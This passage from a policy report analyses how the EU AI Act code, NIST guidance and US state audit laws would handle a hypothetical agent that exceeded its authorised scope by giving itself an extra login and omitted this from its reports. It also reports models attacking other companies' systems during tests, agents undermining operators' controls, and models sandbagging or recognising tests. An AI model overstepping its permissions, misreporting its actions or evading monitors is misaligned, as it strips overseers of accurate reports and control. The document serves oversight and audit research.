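After release, the developer must monitor the model and report serious incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. An unauthorised login that caused no harm would probably not count as a serious incident, as under the draft of EN 18286. But it could count as a near miss, which can oblige the developer to revisit its assessment.

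### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security. In the hypothetical case, it could ask for many more of the 400 transcripts, question the developer's choice of tiers, or run its own tests on the agent.

The Commission's new powers took effect just after a series of incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that an agent carried out a rogue attack during testing. Both companies informed the Commission before they went public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A Commission official responded that developers needed to monitor their systems properly.

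The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers. She did not name the companies.

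One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient. The office appears to be checking one of the Code's strongest requirements, since it asked about external evaluations, but it is unclear whether it asked about misalignment.

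### Developers' own thresholds

Critics of the Code can point out that it lets a developer with a product to sell choose the tiers, the margin and the tests, then decide whether it has passed. For loss of control, the developer can decide that it has passed without any limit on the behaviour that alignment researchers worry about most.

Published frameworks show how much the Code leaves open, since a developer can follow its structure in full and still choose lenient thresholds. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, released a template framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. Its headings closely follow the Code's steps, from risk identification to risk acceptance and estimated timelines for reaching higher risk tiers, and the text under them combines example language with placeholders for the developer to complete. Daws (2026) reported that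 OpenAI has also described how its practices align with the Code.

Defenders can reply that the AI Office does not have to accept those thresholds. The developer must justify them, and without a presumption of conformity the AI Office can find the justification inadequate. Some evidence suggests that it is willing to limit developers' discretion. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, a forum of companies that have signed the Code. These clauses typically let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office would accept them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions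 on evidence and procedure.

The reply is convincing legally, but less so in practice. The AI Office can more easily reject a clause that lowers safeguards than decide that a 2 per cent rate of hidden violations is too high, because it has no published level to compare that rate with. The Office also needs people who can challenge a frontier developer's evidence. The chairs of the Code supported having 100 staff in a safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. The AI Office had added 38 people by August 2026, according to Financial Express.

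A revised Code could deal with part of the problem without waiting for a standard. It could keep the capability tiers and require developers to set a limit on hidden violations, which they can currently omit, once a model reaches a tier at which it might evade supervision. Developers would still choose its value. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, which would put the first one in 2027.

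## NIST's risk management framework and evaluation guidance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a free, voluntary guide that Congress called for in a 2020 law. Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI can follow it. NIST has since added a profile on generative AI and guidance on misuse, evaluation and agents, much of it still in draft.

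The framework mostly deals with AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that produce outputs such as predictions or decisions "for a given set of objectives". SC 42's vocabulary also treats goals as given, and neither definition addresses whether a system has learned the objectives its developers gave it.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST divides risk management into four functions and breaks them down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

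| Function | Subcategories | What the organisation does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff | Policies, accountable executives, an inventory of its AI systems |
| Map | 18 | Describes the system's purpose and setting, identifies impacts | A documented risk tolerance, a list of risks, a first decision on whether to go ahead |
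| Measure | 22 | Chooses metrics, tests the system, tracks risks over time | Documented tests and results, a record of the risks it cannot measure |
| Manage | 13 | Ranks and treats risks, prepares for incidents | A decision on whether to proceed, response plans, a record of the remaining risks |

The subcategories describe outcomes, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." They do not impose "shall" requirements, as an ISO standard would. NIST adds that the actions are not a checklist and that an organisation can select only some of the subcategories.

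An organisation can record its choices in two profiles: a Current Profile, which describes how it manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile, which describes the outcomes it needs. It can then write an action plan to close the gap between them. The developer of the hypothetical agent might write in its Current Profile that it measures how often the agent completes its task, and in its Target Profile that it will also compare the agent's reports with the server's logs. Another developer could leave hidden violations out of both profiles and still use the framework as NIST intended.

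### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Laws and sector rules may set that tolerance. Where no guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST's reason is that the acceptable level of risk depends on the use and changes over time.

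NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where people cannot yet work out how to specify a risk tolerance. Unintended goals look like such a case, because a developer deciding how often an agent may hide an unauthorised action would have no long accident record to consult. The rate at which employees exceed their permissions would be a doubtful benchmark. NIST lists human baselines among the unsolved problems of measurement because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. A 2 per cent rate of violations would also mean something different for an agent than for a workforce, since every copy of the model has the same tendency.

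One passage limits the developer's discretion. If a system presents unacceptable risk, such as a risk of catastrophe, NIST advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risk under control. Including development matters for an agent that could do damage during training. But the organisation judges for itself whether its system's risk is unacceptable, and the advice is not binding.

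### Measuring safety and validity

Measure 2.6, the subcategory on safety, is worded more strongly than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Under it, the system to be deployed is "demonstrated to be safe", its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and it "can fail safely". A developer that read this wording literally would need evidence about the system itself, not just records of the developer's procedures.

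The details weaken this considerably. The evaluation covers safety risks "as identified in the MAP function", so a developer that did not list unintended goals under Map has no reason to test for them under Measure. NIST also defines a safe system narrowly, as one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The hiring agent arguably endangered none of these when it gave itself an extra login to finish a slow task.

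NIST applies the idea of failing safely in particular to a system that has to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge, such as a medical model that sees an unfamiliar disease and should refer the patient to a doctor. The idea fits less well when an agent goes outside its scope and omits this from its report, because the agent may understand its task perfectly well. NIST's suggested safety metrics (reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times to failures) are also less suited to this case. A response time means little if nobody notices the failure, though monitoring could help if it does not rely on the agent's own account.

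Measure 2.5 calls for a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable. Validation means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, so it has the same limits as the European drafts' assessment against an intended purpose. NIST defines robustness more broadly, to include uses that nobody initially anticipated, and says a robust system should minimise potential harm to people even in an unexpected setting. This comes close to covering how a model behaves in situations nobody tested. However, Measure 2.5 only calls for the developer to document the limits of generalisability. A developer could honestly write that it tested the agent on office tasks and that the results may not hold elsewhere, without providing any evidence about what happens elsewhere.

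Some less prominent subcategories are more useful for judging a model's goals:

- **Map 2.3** includes construct validation, which means checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test that counts violations after retraining measures the agent's behaviour, and the developer would need an argument to treat it as a measure of the agent's aim.
- **Measure 1.1** has the organisation document the risks that it will not or cannot measure.
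- **Measure 2.13** has it evaluate whether its own metrics and test processes work.
- **Measure 3.2** has it consider how to track risks for which no metrics exist yet.

A developer that followed these four would have to write down that it does not know whether retraining changed the agent's aim. This would be valuable to readers, because a developer can otherwise report many good test results without mentioning the question that the tests could not answer.

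Measure 2.9, which requires the developer to explain and validate the AI model, could also bear on goals. NIST separates explainability, which concerns how a system reached a decision, from interpretability, which concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. It suggests that developers can often address interpretability problems by describing why a system made a particular prediction. If that description came from the hypothetical agent itself, it would be weak evidence, because the agent's reports have already left out the actions that matter.

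### Matching the framework to ISO/IEC 42001

NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that already have a management system can use it to find which of their records are relevant.

NIST matches Measure 2.6 with ISO/IEC 42001's controls on verification and validation, monitoring and event logs, and with its clause on repeating risk assessments. It matches Measure 2.5 with the same verification and validation control and with controls on deployment, technical documentation and information for users. The two documents overlap in subject but are not equivalent. An organisation can have all these controls in place without demonstrating that its system is safe, because the controls only require it to define tests and criteria and then use them. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not show that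 the outcome in Measure 2.6 has been achieved.

Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". NIST's crosswalk matches this measure to ISO/IEC 42001's internal audit programme, among other provisions. A company can use its own staff to satisfy the provisions on independence in either document.

### A revision in progress

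NIST does not seem to have released a revised version of the framework by late 2026. It says on the project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it is revising version 1.0. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unsigned reference page, also found no version 2.0 as of May 2026.

The changes known so far have little to do with a model's goals. According to NIST, the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST could use the same revision to add a subcategory on agents that act outside their instructions. It had already planned a formal review of the framework by 2028.

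### Twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's companion document on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is numbered AI 600-1 and usually called the Generative AI Profile. NIST released it on 26 July 2024 to help organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and choose actions to manage them. Like the framework, it is voluntary.

The profile's actions address 12 risks:

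| Subject | Risks |
|---|---|
| Harmful or false content | Confabulation (false output that sounds confident); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or degrading content; harmful bias; information integrity |
| Security and dangerous knowledge | Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; information security |
| Rights and resources | Data privacy; intellectual property; environmental impacts |
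| How people and companies use the technology | Human-AI configuration; value chain and component integration |

The grouping in the left column is added here for convenience. The 12 risks do not include loss of control, deception by a model or misaligned goals. By contrast, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to always consider the risk of loss of control, and lists deception and misalignment among the causes of that risk.

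A developer could still classify the hypothetical agent's behaviour under NIST's risk categories. An unauthorised login belongs under information security. A misleading report that causes an engineer to trust the agent too much might come under human-AI configuration, and the effect on the hiring company under value chain. But these categories sort problems mainly by their consequences, so a developer could file the four violations under three of them, handle each violation competently, and never ask whether they had a common cause in what the model was trying to do.

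### Misuse, uplift and attacks

NIST's later guidance on dangerous models has focused on how people could misuse them. The second public draft of AI 800-1 covers misuse risk, and its contents list shows separate appendices for chemical and biological misuse and for cyber misuse. The hypothetical agent went beyond its scope during ordinary tasks, which is not the kind of risk the draft covers.

NIST's newer draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure how much AI helps such people. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence.

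Uplift is how much more people can achieve with access to a model than without it. In a hypothetical study, 100 people attempt a hacking exercise with ordinary internet access and 20 succeed. Another 100 people use a model as well, and 35 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift measures capability, so a model with safe goals and one with unsafe goals could produce the same figure. But trusting that figure still requires an assumption about the model's goals, because a model that deliberately gave poor help during the study would appear less dangerous than it is.

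In November NIST (2026) published another draft, a new edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It covers attacks on AI, with a focus on agents, and classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, not by the agent's goals.

### Testing and monitoring

Organisations that want to design their own tests can use the draft of NIST AI 200-2, the "TEVV-Athlon" framework, which NIST released for comment in August 2026. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it is meant as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

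Letting each company design its own assessment suits alignment in one respect, because a useful test of an agent depends on its permissions and the work it does. A bank and a software company would need different tasks to test whether an agent stays within its scope. But the results are hard to compare. If one agent shows no violations in a bank's test and another shows three in a software company's, a regulator cannot tell which agent is safer.

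In July 2026, NIST started a programme that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes as a testbed for evaluating models' performance on sequestered data, meaning data kept out of general circulation. Developers cannot train on test tasks they cannot see. The hypothetical developer's 200 clean runs may have used tasks that resembled those in the retraining, so secret tasks would give it better evidence. However, a model could still recognise that it was being tested, and the testbed measures performance rather than goals.

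Developers also need to monitor models after release. In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a report on monitoring deployed AI systems, based on three workshops and a literature review (NIST, 2026). It categorizes current practices and lists the gaps. Contributors repeatedly called for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A developer who wants to detect a misaligned agent after release will therefore find a research agenda in the report, but no settled procedure.

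### Agents that act without instruction

NIST came closest to naming unsafe goals as a hazard in October 2026, when it issued 10 voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov reports that the practices cover incidents during training and evaluation in which agents act without instruction and undermine operators' rules, controls or safeguards. They appeared about three months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests.

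This description fits the 4 runs much better than "misuse" or "attack" does. It covers behaviour the agent initiates and includes safeguards meant to preserve human oversight. It also applies before release, when the developer could otherwise argue that a failed test is not an incident.

The practices cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A developer watches for unexpected activity, shuts down undesired behaviour, confirms the agent is contained before work resumes, and notifies the government. These steps concern the response to an incident. Containment can make the next run safer even if the developer doesn't know why the agent misbehaved.

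NIST is planning more guidance along these lines. Its road map, Internal Report 8621, came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part could matter more for alignment, because workshop participants recognised that a technically secure system can still cause harm through its own unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine what developers should log.

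The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, led the work on the October practices. It now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it also evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the US administration's arrangements for testing them before deployment.

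Outsiders may now learn little from those evaluations. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregated news report, states that the centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments, lacks a permanent director and receives $10 million a year. The centre did publish the draft on uplift in late November, so it has not stopped publishing altogether. If its assessments remain unpublished, customers can read NIST's advice on testing models without seeing the results of NIST's own tests.

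The same report quotes Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, who criticizes earlier methods of testing agents for checking only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missing errors in the steps along the way. The hypothetical agent might have passed all 200 of its original runs on that basis.

### The 4 runs under NIST's guidance

Suppose the developer adopts all 72 subcategories and the October practices, and compares the agent's reports with the server's logs after every run.

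If the 4 violations fell at random among the first 200 runs, the first would come around the 40th run on average. Under the October practices, the developer would stop there, contain the agent and notify the government before resuming. If the developer stopped permanently, it would have 1 violation in 40 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1 to about 13 per cent. After confirming containment, it would therefore have good reason to finish the test and narrow that range.

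The developer then adds hidden violations to its list of risks under the framework's Map function and sets a tolerance. The original model's observed rate would be acceptable with a tolerance of 3 per cent, but not with a tolerance of 1 per cent. The 200 clean runs after retraining would not show that the retrained model is within the 1 per cent tolerance either, because they rule out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes roughly 300 clean runs, so a careful developer would run at least that many tests. The framework does not set this number, but Measure 2.6 refers to demonstrating that the risk is within the tolerance.

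Under Measure 1.1, the developer records that it cannot determine whether retraining changed the agent's aim. Under Manage 1.1, it decides whether to proceed. An executive could read that record, judge the benefits worth the uncertainty, and release the model without outside approval.

The company that builds a hiring product might fare better under NIST's framework than under the European rules. Under Manage 1.4, the developer documents the remaining risks to "downstream acquirers" as well as end users, and under Manage 4.3 it communicates incidents and errors to relevant parties. A developer that took both seriously would tell the hiring company about the 4 runs. NIST also warns that a developer may not be transparent about the metrics it used, and that its risk tolerance may differ from its customer's. The hiring company should therefore ask for the results instead of accepting an assurance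 that the model passed.

Nobody certifies organisations against the framework. It has no mandatory requirements and lets each user choose among the outcomes, so a certifier would have no fixed list to check. The answers to the five questions reflect this:

| Question | AI Risk Management Framework | What newer guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the model itself? | In part; it mainly covers systems, but some subcategories concern models | The October practices cover agents during training and evaluation |
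| Does it name unsafe goals as a hazard? | No | The October practices name agents that undermine controls without instruction |
| Does it prescribe a method of evidence? | No; it describes outcomes, such as documented tests | The AI 200-2 draft offers a method for designing one's own assessment |
| Does it set a level that results must meet? | No; the organisation sets its own tolerance | Under AI 200-2, assessments follow each organisation's own objectives |
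| Does it require an outside check? | No; internal experts are enough | The October practices recommend notifying the government of incidents |

### From voluntary guidance to obligation

Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight without becoming law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that another NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, could become a de facto benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

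The same could happen with the AI Risk Management Framework. After an agent caused damage, a plaintiff could point to Measure 2.6 and argue that a careful developer would have shown that its system was safe. The developer could reply that, under the framework, developers choose their own risk tolerance and which subcategories to apply. The October practices might be harder to dismiss because they describe specific steps. A company that had seen an agent evade its controls and let it keep working would have to justify departing from published government advice.

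A contract can use the framework's vocabulary to set requirements that are binding and more precise. For example, a customer could require evidence for Measure 2.6 and set the threshold that NIST leaves out, such as a rate of hidden violations below 1 in 10,000 tasks at 95 per cent confidence. By the earlier calculation, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a violation. The customer could also ask for the list of unmeasured risks under Measure 1.1 and for an outside evaluator.

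### The value of flexibility

Flexibility is useful while methods of testing agents are changing quickly. If researchers published a reliable test for hidden goals tomorrow, a developer could adopt it under Measure 1.1 without waiting for an amendment. NIST can also produce separate guidance quickly. Its practices on agents took months, while the European standard on risk management was still a draft three years after the Commission's first request. But NIST has not replaced version 1.0 of the framework itself, nearly four years after publishing it.

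NIST's framework can accommodate any new test, but it also lets developers choose not to run it. Two companies could both say they follow the framework even if only one has ever looked for hidden violations. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 risks a finding of nonconformity if it breaks its own criteria. But a company that only follows NIST's framework can write "demonstrated to be safe" in its Target Profile, fail to demonstrate it, and release the model without anyone outside the company finding out.

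## What auditors of frontier developers are asked to check

NIST's framework does not require anyone outside the company to check a developer that follows it. Several American measures from 2026 deal with outside auditors. Their value for alignment depends on the audit criterion, which is the standard the auditor compares the developer or its model against. In the hypothetical case, an auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, whether those tests followed a published standard, or whether the agent stays within its authorised scope. A developer could pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

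| Measure | Does a developer have to be audited? | Audit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates the auditors, from 2029 | State law, as reflected in the developer's internal controls |
| California SB 813 | No | Metrics and methods that the verifier proposes |
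| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | None |
| White House accord | Only by voluntary commitment | Apparently the company's internal controls |

### Illinois: the developer's own framework

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

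The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which requires the developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to compare the developer's conduct with its own framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, and the incorporation of national and international standards. The law does not name any standard. A developer could write that it consults ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, and the auditor would check whether it does.

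The law at least partly covers unsafe goals. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. But the developer sets the thresholds itself, and the law describes them as capability thresholds. It does not require a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority.

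The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It gets access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law does not mention running the model. An auditor could argue that some tests are necessary, but a developer could answer that records are enough to show whether it followed its framework.

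The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Any recommendations concern how the developer can improve its processes for complying. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. Legislators considered the audit's content with some care. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified it after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

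The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the developer has broken its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. A bad audit does not by itself stop the developer from releasing a model or keeping it on the market.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is true of the developer's conduct, which an outsider will now verify, but the law leaves the developer to test the model's behavior.

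### California: rules for the auditors

California enacted two laws in September 2026 that concern auditors more than developers. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 does not require any developer to commission one.

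Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards that suit the system or model, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor would find ISO/IEC 42001 for management processes but no standard that sets a test for unintended goals. Because of that qualification, the auditor could still conduct a lawful audit without such a standard. Each auditor must give the state a procedure that lists the standards it applies, whether from ISO, NIST or elsewhere, and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid.

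AB 1405's requirement that the auditor's report describe the audit's limitations could be especially useful here. These include matters within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in evidence or access. An auditor who was asked about hidden violations but saw only summaries of the test runs would have to disclose that. If the scope left out hidden violations, the auditor would have no such gap to report.

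SB 813 comes closer to an examination of the model. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California will designate "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria for choosing among applicants, with help from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. A verifier could therefore propose a test for hidden goals, and the state could consider the quality of that test.

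No developer has to hire a verifier, and designation does not mean the state endorses any model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Its main legal effect is in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, where an audit performed under a standard identified through the scheme is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Earlier versions of the bill were much more ambitious. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models as safe and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. Each would have needed a plan for risks that included model autonomy and exfiltration (a model's escape from the developer's computers). Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care.

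Legislators later replaced this with a state commission. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with the law, and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond it. Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and its standards but kept the verifiers that would have used them. BSA, a software industry group, approved of the removal.

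### New York and the White House accord

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required an annual independent audit of compliance when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. An amendment then removed the audit, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final law has no audit requirement. The replacement text from the New York State Senate has sections on transparency, reporting and violations, but none on audits. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would add third-party verification of compliance. The dropped audit would have checked compliance with the law's safety and security requirements, not whether a model's goals were safe.

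The White House accord has the broadest support but the least legal force, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls would most likely check whether a company has suitable rules and follows them. That could include a rule about hidden violations, if the company has one.

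### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This decision closely resembles the hypothetical one.

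OpenAI set the criterion, ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision. No American law then in force required an outside audit of any of this. The reported finding is public but hard to interpret, because "not reliably" could describe a failure rate of 2 per cent or 20 per cent. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know the rate, the number and type of tests, and any limit OpenAI had set before it saw the results.

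The case is good evidence that a developer can measure something close to alignment and act on it at a commercial cost. But an audit might have added little. Suppose SB 315's audit duty had already applied and OpenAI had released the model anyway. An auditor would have had clear grounds to object if OpenAI's framework prohibited releasing models that exceed their scope as often as this one did in testing. Without such a rule, the auditor could have recorded substantial compliance. A competitor with the same test results and a looser framework could have released its model and passed its audit.

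### What a certificate of alignment would need

An auditor could check the model instead if a suitable certification scheme existed. SC 42 has two relevant projects. ISO/IEC 42107 is about designing conformity assessment schemes for AI, and ISO/IEC 26582 is about assessing functional correctness.

A conformity assessment scheme is a set of rules that identifies what the assessor examines, what requirements that object must meet, and how the assessor checks whether it meets them. Guidance on designing schemes can help with all three, but somebody still has to supply the requirements. Functional correctness is the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision its users need. The hypothetical agent might do very well on this measure, and an assessor would catch its 4 violations only if the specification defined a correct result as one the agent reached within its scope and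 reported in full.

A scheme for the agent's behaviour would be difficult but possible. Its owner would have to settle several matters:

- **The object.** The certificate would have to name a version of the model, along with the tools and permissions it had during testing.
- **The requirement.** "Stays within its authorised scope and reports every action" is specific enough to check against server logs.
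- **The pass level.** To show a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, an assessor would need about 3,000 clean runs.
- **The tasks.** The developer must not have trained on them, and they must resemble the work the certificate covers.
- **Expiry.** Retraining or a new set of tools would require another assessment.

Such a certificate would be useful to the company that builds the hiring product, but it would not cover the model's goals. To certify those, the assessor would also need a method with known error rates. The assessor could estimate these rates by testing the method on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden goals. Suppose the method detects 90 out of 100 such models and wrongly flags 5 out of 100 normal ones. If 10 per cent of the models submitted for certification had an unintended goal, a model that passed would have about a 1.2 per cent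 chance of having one. If the method detected only half of the models with unintended goals, that chance would be about 5.5 per cent, so a pass would cut the risk by less than half.

These figures would hold only if the method worked as well on goals that arise by accident in training as on goals that researchers planted. The true detection rate could be much lower if a model recognised that it was being assessed. Until someone can estimate that rate for real models, an assessor who certified that a model's goals are safe would be claiming more than they know.

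### The 4 runs before an Illinois auditor

Suppose it is 2028 and the hypothetical developer is large enough for SB 315 to apply. It has released the retrained model after 200 clean runs, and its annual audit begins eight months later. The law does not require an audit before release, so customers have already been using the agent for most of a year. (Under the EU's code of practice, external evaluators would normally have tested the model before release.)

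The auditor first checks what the framework requires. If it prohibits the release of any agent that hides violations in more than 1 per cent of test runs, the developer complied, because it held back the original model and found no violations in the new one. If the framework requires the developer to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the developer did not comply, because 200 clean runs rule out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. The auditor would have to describe this as a deviation if it was material, and the developer could face a penalty. If the framework sets thresholds only for biological weapons and cyberattacks, the auditor has no limit to apply to the 4 runs.

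The developer might also have had to report the 4 runs to the state within 72 hours. SB 315 defines a "critical safety incident" to include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The runs may meet the first condition, because the developer had set ordinary tasks and was not trying to provoke deception. They probably fail the second, because an unauthorised login in a test is weak evidence of an increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The auditor would have to find that risk in the evidence about this model, although an alignment researcher could argue that the same tendency would be catastrophic in a more capable model with more access.

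The audit could still reveal the 4 runs. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer had announced that its tests found no sign of the agent evading control, an auditor with access to the original results could challenge that claim. A developer that said nothing about this would face less risk of violating the law, unless its framework treated the runs as part of a catastrophic risk assessment, in which case it would have to publish a summary of the results when it released the model.

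### Commitments and whether they suffice

Supporters of these audits can point out that a developer's promises have been hard to check until now. A company could publish a demanding framework, ignore it under competitive pressure, and count on outsiders not finding out. To avoid being caught under SB 315, it would have to hide this from an auditor with access to unredacted records, and employees who reported violations would have legal protection. A company that wanted to loosen a limit would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. These measures do not require agreement on how to test a model's goals.

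The audits would also create work for a profession that barely exists. An auditor needs to know how to read an agent's logs, question a sample size and protect trade secrets, and these skills would also apply to an audit of the model itself. Making auditors independent will take some work too. METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the inquiry used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. Illinois and California both prohibit payments that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor can comply with that rule and still need the developer's help to afford the investigation.

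Critics can accept all of this and still object that a developer may be keeping a weak promise. Penalties could even encourage weak promises. A developer that commits to a 1 per cent limit on hidden violations risks a fine if it exceeds the limit, while it is much harder to prove that a developer has broken a commitment to "appropriate testing". A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer wording. The published audit reports would help customers notice the difference, but only if they read the frameworks as well as the auditors' conclusions.

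The critics have the better argument about what can be concluded from an audit. MultiState notes that California's working group on AI policy called for "independent risk assessment", which would have to cover the model's dangers as well as the developer's compliance with its own rules. It still makes sense to start by auditing commitments, because those audits can begin before anyone agrees on what the commitments should contain. A further bill in the New York State Senate would require the state to adopt regulations by July 2028 that set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. If those regulations required every framework to include a limit on hidden violations, an auditor who checked only whether a developer had followed its framework would also be checking compliance with that limit.

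## Explanations for what the standards leave out

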